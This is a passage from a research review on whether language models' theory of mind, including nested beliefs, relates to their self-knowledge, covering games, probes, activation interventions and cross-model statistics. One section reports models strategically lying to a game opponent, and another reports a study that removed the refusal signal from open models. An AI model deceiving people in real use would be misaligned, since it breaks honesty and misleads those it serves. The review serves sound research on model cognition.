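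Ackerman regards the link with "I" as evidence that reasoning does more than trigger memorised answers. But the models chose their own wording, so "I" may be more common in models that are better at the game. Telling the same model to write "I" in some runs and "you" in others would show whether the wording itself helps.

### Where the failure lies

A model that passes when it should ask may have failed to detect that it lacks information, or may have detected this but failed to choose the right move. Ackerman ran two control experiments, both without written reasoning, to distinguish these two failures.

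One replaced the story with a list of what each player knows or believes. For a model that has left the room, the list gives what was in the container when it left and adds, "Things can happen while you are out of the room." The rules and points stayed the same. These are the average scores for the seven models:

| Task | Story | List |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% |
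| True or false belief | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Teammate or opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% |

With the list, six of the seven models scored 100% on self-knowledge, while DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 60.0% to 43.3%. So most of these models can choose the right action when they are told who knows what. The result also makes it less likely that they chose to pass in the original version because of the points, since the points were the same in both versions. It doesn't rule this out, because the added sentence implies that something may have moved, which gives a model that picks up on it more reason to ask.

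The other control kept the story but replaced the action with a question. Six of the models had to say whether they knew for certain what was in the container, and whether B did. They were right about B 95.0% of the time and about themselves 61.5% of the time. GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 52.5% on themselves. No points depended on the answer, so these models weren't just betting that the apple was still there. This is the best evidence that the stronger models fail to recognise their own ignorance. Their failure also differs from the one in the story about Mary, where models could say what she knew but didn't use it.

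The seven weakest models that Ackerman could still test seem to have a different problem, which is turning what they know into the right action. When they answered in words, they were right about themselves 73.8% of the time, more often than the stronger models. But they scored only 39.3% when they had to act, and 48.9% with the list.

The controls provide less evidence about how models handle true and false beliefs. The stronger models could almost always name the object that B wrongly believed was in the container, but Ackerman scored this question only when B's belief was false. Models already tend to act correctly in those scenarios, by telling B. Their typical mistake is to tell B something B already believes, and the controls don't include a question about B's belief in those cases.

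The comparison between self and teammate isn't quite fair either. When B is wrong, the story describes the change that B missed, but when the model is ignorant, the story never mentions a change, and the model has to realise that one could have happened. Models may be bad at considering events that a story leaves out, whoever missed them. The existing scenarios don't test this, because the model has always seen everything relevant when B answers. Ackerman could test it by having both the model and B leave while C stays, then asking whether B knows for certain what is in the box. If models wrongly said yes, their problem would be with unseen events in general rather than with modelling themselves.

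### Lying to an opponent

When an opponent has to answer, the model can lie, but it loses half a point for doing so. If the opponent knows there is an apple in the bag, a successful lie stops the other team from earning a point. If the opponent already has a false belief about what's in the bag, lying wastes half a point. Ackerman calls it strategic deception when a model lies in the first case and passes in the second, so always lying doesn't qualify.

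Without written reasoning, the seven stronger models made the strategic choice 14.8% of the time, or 28.6% when given the list of what everyone knew. Models that reasoned in writing did much better. In one scenario, GPT-5-chat passed when it had to act immediately. When it could reason first, it worked out that C had seen the apple go into the bag, and told C that the bag contained a brick. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier versions, which Ackerman thinks may be due to training on their character. A low rate of lying can therefore reflect reluctance to lie as much as inability.

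A model that lied carefully would also consider whether C will believe a message from the other team. That depends on what C thinks the model is trying to do, which is a belief about the model itself. But the game accepts any lie to an opponent who knows the truth, so it doesn't test whether the model has considered this.

### Player A is only a role

The core tasks are first-order, because the model has to know whether B is right about the bag but not what B thinks the model knows. The game can therefore show that models handle their own knowledge differently from others', but it can't show whether second-order theory of mind helps with self-knowledge.

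The "self" in the game is also a role in a story. Player A has left a room that the model was never in, and the correct action follows from the rules. A model's score on the self-knowledge task is therefore weak evidence of how well it predicts its own behaviour.

The game could be extended to test both second-order theory of mind and self-knowledge. Suppose you are player A, and you leave the room and watch through a window as D swaps the apple in the box for a ball. B sees the swap but doesn't notice you watching. Before you have to say what is in the box, B can give up half a point to tell you about the ball. B should do so, because B thinks you still believe the box holds an apple. To predict this, a model has to work out what B thinks A believes. In a separate run, researchers could also ask the model what it would do as player A, and compare its prediction with its actual move.

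### Delegating and answering again

Two earlier games test what models know about their own answers. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, gave 17 models difficult questions about science and general facts. In the Delegate Game, the model sees how well a simulated teammate did on 50 questions. For each new question, it decides whether to answer it or leave it to the teammate. A model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong should delegate those.

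Ackerman compared these decisions with how the models had done on the same questions earlier, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The correlation was at most 0.3. The decisions correlated more strongly, at nearly 0.5, with a direct measure of a model's uncertainty, which was how widely it spread its probabilities over the possible answers. Many models therefore seem to have some access to their own uncertainty, but they don't use it well. Several delegated more questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than its better member alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

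Part of the problem may be a reluctance to delegate. Almost all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some, particularly OpenAI's, were very hesitant to delegate even when the teammate had got everything right. The model has to judge the teammate's ability, but the teammate has no beliefs for it to track.

The Second Chance Game is closer to self-prediction. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. The prompt says the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to anticipate what it would normally say. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so Ackerman also told them that their response had been lost and asked them to choose again. The score compares how often the model changes its answer in the two versions:

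score = (c_wrong − c_lost) / (1 − c_lost)

Here c_wrong is the share of answers a model changes when told the answer was wrong, and c_lost is the share it changes when told the answer was lost. A model that changes 60% of its answers when told they were wrong and 20% when told they were lost would score 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. In Ackerman's summary, even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

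A model could raise its score without anticipating its answer, by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or becoming generally less consistent. Ackerman checked for signs of each. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored higher on both sets of multiple-choice questions in a way that none of these behaviours could explain. These three models had no special training in self-prediction, unlike the models in the 2024 experiments on predicting a letter of an answer.

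Even so, their success doesn't establish privileged access, because many models may be prone to the same wrong answer. Ackerman didn't test whether another model could avoid GPT-4o's earlier answers just as well.

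## Belief representations and interventions inside the model

With openly available models, researchers can study the computation that produces an answer, which can't be determined from the answer alone. As a model processes text, its internal activity consists of a long list of numbers for each token, which each layer of the network changes. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that vary with what a character believes, then change the patterns to see whether the model's answer changes too.

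### Reading a belief with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier whose only input is a model's internal activity. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on Mistral-7B, a small, older model. In one of their stories, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and recorded the activity at the last token of each attention head, a part of the network that moves information between tokens.

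For each head, they trained a probe to predict whether Noor would believe the statement:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the head's activity, w and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability. Other probes were trained to predict whether the statement was true in the story, and many heads carried enough information for that. Most probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing, but those on some heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

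A successful probe shows that the information is there, not that the model uses it. Zhu and colleagues therefore also pushed the activity of the most informative heads in a chosen direction while the model answered questions:

new x = x + α · s · θ

θ is the direction, s is how much the activity normally varies along it, and α is the strength of the push. The most effective direction was the one that the probes associated with a statement that Noor believes but that is false. These are the shares of belief questions that two models answered correctly:

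| Model and push | Noor saw the swap | Noor missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, "believed but false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, "believed but false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last column matters most, because a model whose answers don't depend on what Noor saw can't get both versions right. Mistral's score there almost doubled, so the push made its answers depend more on what she saw. DeepSeek's score there barely changed, because it improved on false beliefs but got worse on true ones. This suggests that the push mainly made it give one kind of answer more often.

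In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues probed models of different sizes and added control tasks to check that the probes weren't just picking up accidental patterns. They found that larger and fine-tuned models represent other people's beliefs better. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, these representations shift when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter, while the representation of what is true in the story stays fairly stable. This instability may partly explain why small changes to a story can alter a model's answer.

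### The "self" is an all-knowing reader

The "self" in Zhu and colleagues' title refers to what they call the oracle, a spectator who knows everything in the story. They count a statement as the model's own belief if it is true in the story. Mistral has read the whole story, so it presumably has this information. But the probe can't distinguish "I believe the pitcher contains almond milk" from "the pitcher contains almond milk".

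*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the result as a distinction between self and other, but the experiment shows only that the model's activity separates Noor's belief from the facts. Any system that reliably answers false-belief questions needs some such separation, and it can have one without representing itself. Zhu and colleagues warn against treating their study as evidence of self-awareness.

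To find a self-model, researchers would need cases where the model's own information differs from the facts. Ackerman's game has such cases, because the model plays someone who has left the room and can't know what is in the box now. A probe trained to detect a teammate's ignorance could be applied to the model's own role. If the probe also worked for that role, a model that failed to ask for help would have information about its ignorance but not be using it.

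### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps between story and answer, mainly in Llama 3 70B. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person couldn't know. For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", it seems to work like this:

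1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and coffee are all second.
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", which ties the three together.
3. It also copies those two marks from the question to the end of the prompt, and looks back for a drink with matching marks. This gives it "second drink" but not yet the word.
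4. It looks back again for the second drink and retrieves "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. Their evidence comes from copying the model's activity from one story into the same place in another. They wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, then copied the activity at its last token into the original story. When they copied activity from after layer 56, the answer changed from coffee to tea, so they had copied the word itself. When they copied activity from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to beer.

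Beer is the first drink in the original story, just as tea is the first drink in the second. But beer isn't the right answer in either story, and the second story doesn't mention it. The activity in those layers must therefore carry something like "first drink". A model that only matched familiar phrases probably wouldn't produce this result.

Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. Bob now knows about the coffee in the cup, so the answer to a question about his belief changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues think the model gives the sentence about who can see whom a mark of its own, and looks back to it while processing the question. They tested this by copying activity from a story where one character can see the other into a story where they can't:

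| Where they replaced the activity | Layers where this changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer | After 31 |
| Both | After 10 |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two replacements worked only when made together. This fits a lookup that compares two copies of the same mark, since replacing only one would leave them mismatched. The model may be retrieving Carla's mark, which would let it search her drink as well as Bob's, but stories with only two characters can't confirm this.

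None of the questions is second-order. The answer to "What does Carla think Bob believes the cup contains?" would depend on whether Carla knows that Bob can see her, and the stories don't specify this. The main stories also contain no false beliefs, because nobody changes what is in a container after filling it. Prakash and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same mechanism in stories like Noor's, which do contain false beliefs. They analysed only questions that the model had answered correctly, so their results explain its successes better than its mistakes. Experiments in which You and colleagues hid parts of a story suggest that, for nested questions, models often retrieve the event for a shorter chain of beliefs than the one in the question.

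A model could use much of this mechanism, including the marks and lookbacks, to answer questions that aren't about minds, such as "What did Carla put in the cup?" The only step that clearly involves working out what a person knows is the one about who can see whom.

### A first look at second-order beliefs

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested a second-order case. Their main experiments use short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a small part of the model's activity, which they call a slot, that holds the colour. When they replaced its contents with those from a text about another colour, the answer changed to that colour. A slot they found using questions about belief had about 90% as much control over questions about reality, so the slot works for both beliefs and facts.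 Another part, which they call a router, selects whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality.

These experiments also show why a probe isn't enough to establish what controls the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe at the colour word always identified whether the colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality, but the slot at that word, which controls the answer, doesn't separate the two.

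In the second-order text, Ben thinks a cup is blue, but Anna knows it is red. The model has to name the colour that Anna thinks Ben believes the cup to be. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first-order slot had 90% as much control over this answer as over first-order ones. Steele and colleagues conclude that a belief about a belief goes into the same slot as any other belief. But the right answer, blue, is also what Ben thinks. A model could therefore answer correctly by treating this as a first-order question about Ben, and the same slot would then control both answers.

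A second experiment avoids this problem. It used a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and a story about deception in which the nested belief differs from the first-order one. The nested question had its own router, and neither router could replace the other. If this holds for other models, they may store a belief about a belief as they store other information but need a separate mechanism to select it. That would help explain why a model can represent what Ben thinks and still answer the question about Anna incorrectly. So far, each of the two results comes from a single model, and Steele and colleagues call them preliminary.

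### Switching off the units for theory of mind

If two abilities rely on the same mechanisms in a model, damaging those mechanisms should impair both. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested this for theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning, which is the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 open models, average scores on the two abilities correlated at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than two language tests did, after controlling for model size and type. The language tests cover grammar and simple inference, so general capability could still explain much of the link.

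The researchers then looked for the shared mechanism in 20 of the models. They compared activity on questions that require reasoning about a mind with activity on similar questions that don't. In one example, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out, and the model has to say where he will look first. The matching control question is about a printed bus schedule that has gone out of date. The researchers switched off the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of question, never more than 1% of the total. In a control run, they switched off the same number of units whose activity differed least.

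Theory of mind fell by 0.25 and pragmatics by 0.30 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, which isn't in percentage points. These drops were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than in the control run, which switched off unresponsive units. The control therefore seems to have done about three-quarters as much damage, so most of the harm wasn't specific to units that respond to minds.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also predicted that performance would drop more on pragmatics than on the language tests, but the data didn't clearly support this. Switching off the units hurt object tracking about as much as it hurt the other two abilities. Part of what theory of mind and pragmatics share may therefore be the kind of bookkeeping that Prakash and colleagues describe. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right.

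*Mechanist* (2026) reports more specialised parts in Pythia models, attention heads that it calls belief heads. Some are for personal beliefs and others are for beliefs that a text attributes to someone. As the models improved on each kind of question during training, masking the corresponding heads had a larger effect. The study found similar heads in OLMo models.

The same approach could test whether theory of mind and self-knowledge share a mechanism. Researchers would switch off the units for theory of mind, then measure how well the model predicts its own behaviour. They would also need to measure object tracking, because a general loss of the ability to keep track of information could lower both theory-of-mind and self-prediction scores. None of these studies tested self-prediction.

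### Claiming a mind without getting better at reading minds

Kim and colleagues did intervene on something related to the self, but it was self-attribution of mind. As the first section explained, they removed the internal signal behind refusals of harmful requests from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. These are the average changes, with approximate 95% intervals for the theory-of-mind tests calculated from the published standard errors:

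| Measure | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (0–10) | +2.9 | +3.3 |
| Consciousness (0–10) | +2.1 | +2.6 |
| Sentience (0–10) | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| Personhood (0–10) | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| Soul (0–10) | +2.4 | +2.8 |
| MoToMQA, mental states (percentage points) | +2.4 (−5 to +10) | −3.3 (−10 to +4) |
| Hi-ToM (percentage points) | −4.2 (−9 to +1) | +2.0 (−2 to +6) |
| SimpleToM (percentage points) | +0.8 (−2 to +4) | +0.3 (−1 to +2) |

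The fall on Hi-ToM is the only sign of harm to theory of mind, and it is probably due to chance. Kim and colleagues give a p-value of 0.063, although the standard error in their table implies about 0.10. After correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value is 0.567. Without written reasoning, the Hi-ToM score rose instead.

Although the changes weren't significant, the intervals still allow for a loss of up to nine or ten points on Hi-ToM and MoToMQA. The models may also have had little ability to lose. In Prakash and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B correctly answered only 35% of the simple questions about Bob and Carla, and 9% when the story said who could see whom. The Hi-ToM score also combines all orders of question, so it can't show whether second-order reasoning in particular changed.

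The intervention also made the models attribute more mind to other non-human things, by about as much as to themselves. With written reasoning, their average ratings rose by 2.1 points for themselves, 2.3 for chatbots, 2.1 for technology such as cars and robots, and 2.3 for natural things such as mountains and the ocean. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models' similar answers about chatbots and themselves point to some self-referential processing. The simpler explanation is that the intervention made the models more willing to attribute minds to non-human things in general, including themselves, because the higher ratings for natural things don't require a change in how the models see themselves.

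Kim and colleagues also compared Llama 3 8B before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. That training made the internal pattern for attributing minds to non-human things more opposed to the pattern for refusing, but left the pattern for theory of mind unrelated to refusal. This supports their claim that attributing minds and theory of mind are separate inside the model as well as in its answers. However, they defined the theory-of-mind pattern as the difference between correct and incorrect answers to MoToMQA, so it may partly represent correctness in general.

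The study is therefore reasonable evidence that theory of mind is separate from self-description, but not that it is separate from self-knowledge. Kim and colleagues didn't ask their models to predict anything about themselves, and a model that rates its own consciousness at 8 might predict its own choices no better or worse than one that rates it at 0.

Their intervention would suit such a test because it changes how the models behave. Researchers could ask a model, before and after the intervention, whether it would refuse a particular request and whether AI assistants in general would, then check whether only its predictions about itself changed.

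## Whether nested-belief scores and self-knowledge rise together across models

Researchers could look for a link between second-order theory of mind and self-knowledge by testing many models on both and checking whether the same models do well. No published study appears to have given the same models a second-order test and a self-prediction test. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor their own thinking, still lists the connection with theory of mind as a topic for future work. Researchers have studied the correlation only indirectly, using first-order tests or measures of self-knowledge other than self-prediction.

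### Two test batteries that come close

In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities. The theory-of-mind questions include nested beliefs from Hi-ToM. In the self-knowledge test, a model answers a hard science question and then says whether it knew how to solve it. It scores a point if it says yes after a right answer or no after a wrong one.

This score depends on ability as well as self-knowledge. Suppose one model answers 60% of the questions correctly, another answers 30%, and both always say that they know the answer. They score 60% and 30%, although neither distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. More capable models could therefore score higher on both this test and nested-belief tests without any specific link between the two.

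Models with higher overall scores tended to do worse on two other measures in the battery, even though both count towards the overall score. In one, the model lists the conditions it used to solve a problem. In the other, it answers the same personal question ten times, such as what its favourite ice cream is, and scores higher for consistent answers. Consistency is a poor measure of self-knowledge here, because a model that always answers "vanilla" gets full marks whether or not the answer reflects anything else it does.

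Li and colleagues also compared models with engineers, PhD students and high-school students. On social abilities, the median model beat the best human group by 26.9%. On self-awareness, the weakest human group beat the median model by 50.6%. This is weak evidence that the abilities are separate, because the human self-awareness score rests on only two measures, and the researchers fixed one of them, recognising one's own writing, at 100%. A gap between averages also doesn't show that the two abilities are uncorrelated. Every model could be worse at self-knowledge than at theory of mind, and the best model at one could still be the best at the other.

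*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychology tasks, including one with questions about mental states nested up to seven deep and one where models answer general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence. The confidence score measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. Models averaged 0.57 and people 0.71.

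If theory of mind and self-monitoring were distinct abilities, one might expect the two mind-reading tasks to correlate more with each other than with unrelated tasks, and likewise the two confidence tasks. Hou and colleagues sorted all 13 tasks into five groups of related tasks. The average correlation was 0.02 lower within groups than between them (95% interval for the difference, −0.09 to +0.07). But only one of the 11 within-group pairs consists of the two mind-reading tasks, so the average could easily hide a link between them. Also, 26 of the 54 models did not reliably beat chance on even the simplest factual control questions in the nested-belief test, so their scores on its mental-state questions are hard to interpret.

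### Correlations in the Ask, Tell or Pass game

The closest direct evidence comes from Ackerman, who correlated scores on the game's tasks across models. The tasks involve only first-order beliefs, and self-knowledge means recognising what one's character can't know. Without written reasoning, scores on the tasks about other players generally correlated fairly well with each other, but self-knowledge scores didn't correlate with any of them, or with general ability or release date. With written reasoning, this difference was much smaller.

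The contrast without written reasoning is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three tasks about other players share scenarios. Each includes the same three situations in which teammate B has a false belief and the model should tell B the answer, and in two of the tasks these make up half of the situations. A model that is good at spotting B's mistake, or that simply tends to tell B things, scores higher on all three tasks, so some of the correlation between them comes from the shared situations. The self-knowledge task overlaps with only one of the three.

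Self-knowledge scores also varied less across models than scores for the teammate's knowledge. For 22 models without written reasoning, the published averages and intervals imply standard deviations of about 12 and 22 percentage points, respectively. Several strong models scored exactly 50%, and a correlation can't detect differences between models with the same score. With 22 independent models, even an observed correlation of exactly zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.42 to +0.42.

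The individual scores that Ackerman gives for 14 of the models allow a rough check. These are the correlations between self-knowledge and the teammate's knowledge, calculated from those scores:

| Models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All 14 | +0.47 |
| The seven stronger models | −0.20 |
| The seven weakest models | −0.15 |

The positive correlation comes entirely from the difference between the groups, since the stronger models do better on both tasks on average. Within each group, models that did better on one task did slightly worse on the other, though seven models are far too few to show a real negative link. A difference in general ability can therefore make two scores appear connected. Leaving out the models in the middle also exaggerates the correlation, so the +0.47 doesn't contradict the lack of correlation in the full set.

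### Taking general ability out of the correlation

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would be related among models of equal general ability. If a is the nested-belief score, b the self-knowledge score and g a measure of general ability, the formula is

r(ab, given g) = [r(ab) − r(ag) × r(bg)] / √[(1 − r(ag)²) × (1 − r(bg)²)]

Suppose both scores correlate 0.8 with general ability. This alone produces a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them. If the raw correlation is 0.64, the partial correlation is therefore 0. If the raw correlation is 0.75, the result is

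(0.75 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.31

With 28 models, the 95% interval around 0.31 runs from about −0.08 to 0.61. This includes zero, so even a raw correlation of 0.75 would be compatible here with no specific link between nested-belief scores and self-knowledge. For the interval around 0.31 to exclude zero, even narrowly, a study would need about 43 independent models.

A value of 0.8 is realistic for many standard tests. Researchers estimate how much benchmarks have in common with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain why scores vary together. If one general factor explains 75% of the variation, two average tests with nothing else in common should correlate at about 0.75:

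| Study | Models or tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) | 29 models | Three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning |
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) | 12 tests | General factor explains 65.6% of variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One factor explains 75% |
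| Hou and colleagues | 54 models, 13 psychology tasks | Largest component explains 39% |

The study with three factors doesn't rule out a large general influence, because its tests still correlated at 0.56 on average, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes. In the psychology tasks, the largest component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. The general influence on those tasks seems weaker than on standard benchmarks, perhaps because the benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning. Nested-belief questions could resemble either kind of test, so researchers need to measure their correlation with general ability rather than assume it is 0.8.

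Tsvilodub and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning. A general factor that explained two-thirds of the variation in each would produce about the same correlation, and their language tests only partly controlled for such a factor.

An imperfect control leaves part of the confound in place. In the example where general ability explains the whole raw correlation of 0.64, suppose random error accounts for a fifth of the variation in the measure of general ability. Each score then correlates with that measure at about 0.72 instead of 0.8, and the partial correlation is 0.26 instead of 0, although no specific link exists. A single benchmark or a parameter count is therefore a poor control. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size, the largest component still explained 27% of the remaining variation.

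Release date causes a similar problem. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) arranges benchmark scores by date and finds that they broadly rise from early models to late ones. Two unrelated skills that both improve with each generation will correlate in any sample that spans several years. The table of scores also has large gaps, because developers rarely run old benchmarks on new models and many newer benchmarks didn't exist when the old models came out.

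### Related models and noisy tests

The intervals above assume that each model is an independent data point. Ackerman tested 28 models from only seven providers, and models from one provider often share training data, methods or even a base model. If a company's training happens to help with both nested beliefs and self-knowledge, four of its models will show the same coincidental association and won't count as four independent pieces of evidence.

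If the 28 models contain only as much information as 11 unrelated ones, the interval around a partial correlation of 0.31 would run from about −0.40 to 0.78. To account for similarities within model families, Hou and colleagues calculate intervals by resampling whole families instead of individual models. They also predict each family's scores using only the other families. Their 54 models belong to 23 families, so even a fairly large sample contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

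Random error in the tests has the opposite effect to an imperfect control, since it usually makes a correlation too small. The expected correlation is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of a × reliability of b)

Reliability is the share of variation in a score that isn't random error. In CogBattery, a task in which models bet on their own answers had a reliability of 0.515, while the other tasks ranged from 0.869 to 0.999. If the true correlation between betting and nested-belief performance were 0.60, and the nested-belief test had a reliability of 0.9, random error would lower the observed correlation to about 0.41.

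The betting task also has a floor effect. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet, including some that were good at the underlying task. They mostly seem to have defaulted to one response label, so their bets don't show whether they had any useful sense of when they were right. Ceiling effects cause the same loss of information, as in Introspect-Bench's clue-writing task, where every model scored above 90%.

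### Self-knowledge scores that disagree

Even a large, independent sample would need a good measure of self-knowledge. Five models appear in both Introspect-Bench and the published scores for the Ask, Tell or Pass game, so a small comparison between theory of mind and self-prediction is possible. None of these scores involved written reasoning during the game or the predictions. The correlations in the last row are calculated from the scores of Ackerman and Naphade and colleagues:

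| Model | Teammate's knowledge | Word prediction | Dilemmas | Prompt reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 42.6% | 64.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 55.8% | 63.0% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.7% | 56.4% | 65.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.7% | 50.6% | 62.7% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.3% | 58.6% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Correlation with teammate's knowledge | | −0.54 | −0.52 | +0.81 |

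With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant, and none of these does. Even their direction depends on the choice of task. Gemini 3 Flash is the best of the five at tracking what a teammate knows and the worst at predicting its own words. A researcher who used only prompt reconstruction would have found what looked like a strong link across the same five models.

Prompt reconstruction may be closer to theory of mind than the other tasks. Naphade and colleagues compare it to inferring mental states from behaviour, because the model has to work out which question produced a given answer. A correlation with that task could therefore reflect skill at reasoning backwards from an answer, whoever wrote it.

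Other studies also find that success depends on what models have to predict. Lindsey describes experiments by Laine and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 predicted their own outputs fairly well. But when two decision rules suited a situation equally well, all the models tested were barely better than chance at predicting which one they would follow.

Questionnaires also give mixed results, and how self-aware a model appears can depend on which questions it is asked. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models' stated intentions correlated with their behaviour at +0.25 on average, but at −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it reported. Answers to a personality questionnaire had almost no relation to behaviour.

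*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that models largely agree on which questions are difficult and differ mainly in how readily they say they can answer them, so a model may get a good confidence score by knowing which questions are hard for most models. That knowledge could improve with general ability, which could make confidence scores correlate with nested-belief scores even if the models know nothing specific about themselves.

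A model's reports can also differ from the information it has. For 41 models, CogBattery compared stated confidence with the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. The probability separated right from wrong answers well (0.76), while stated confidence barely did (0.57). Within a typical model, the two correlated at only 0.16. A correlation between theory of mind and self-knowledge could therefore depend on whether researchers measure self-knowledge by reading the probabilities or by asking the model.

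Averaging scores from several self-prediction tasks would reduce random error, but the tasks may measure different abilities. Researchers would first have to show that the scores correlate with each other after controlling for general ability. Otherwise, they should report how self-prediction scores relate to nested-belief scores separately for each task.

### Testing the three hypotheses

A raw correlation across models is compatible with one shared mechanism, with general capability and with separate abilities. The findings so far fit the three hypotheses as follows:

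| Finding | One mechanism | General capability | Separate abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the game without written reasoning, self-knowledge follows neither the other tasks nor general ability | Poor fit, unless the floor hides a link | Poor fit, unless the floor hides a link | Good fit |
| With written reasoning, self-knowledge stands out much less | Fits | Fits | Fits if better reasoning helps with both |
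| Two self-related measures fall as the overall AwarenessBench score rises | Weak evidence against | Weak evidence against | Fits |
| Many benchmark scores share a large general factor | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Across five models, the direction depends on the self-prediction task | Poor fit, but too few models | Poor fit, but too few models | Fits, but too few models |

The game results without written reasoning best fit the view that self-knowledge and reasoning about teammates are separate abilities. But a model that chooses to pass every time scores 50% whether its mechanism for self-knowledge is weak, missing, or the same one it uses for teammates but with too little information about itself, so that score can't distinguish between these explanations.

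General capability is the simplest explanation for the results with written reasoning. A model that can copy out the rules and check who was in the room can use the same procedure for itself and its teammate. That procedure could count as a shared mechanism, but it might work equally well for questions about objects or schedules. We can't tell from the cross-model results whether models have a mechanism for understanding minds or a general ability to follow rules in writing.

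Other results on self-prediction don't settle the matter either. Frontier models had no clear advantage in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, which is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of general ability but consistent with a moderate one. Kim and colleagues studied whether models attribute minds to themselves rather than self-knowledge, so their results fit all three hypotheses.

A better study would use second-order questions that require both layers of belief, several self-prediction tasks and a separate set of benchmarks for general ability. It would need far more than 43 models if many came from the same families. The generic-subject control could help by showing how much better a model predicts itself than it predicts AI systems in general. But subtracting one score from the other can give a much less reliable measure. If both scores have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8, their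 difference has a reliability of only 0.5. Researchers would need many questions per model, as well as many models, before a correlation near zero could count as good evidence that the abilities are unrelated.
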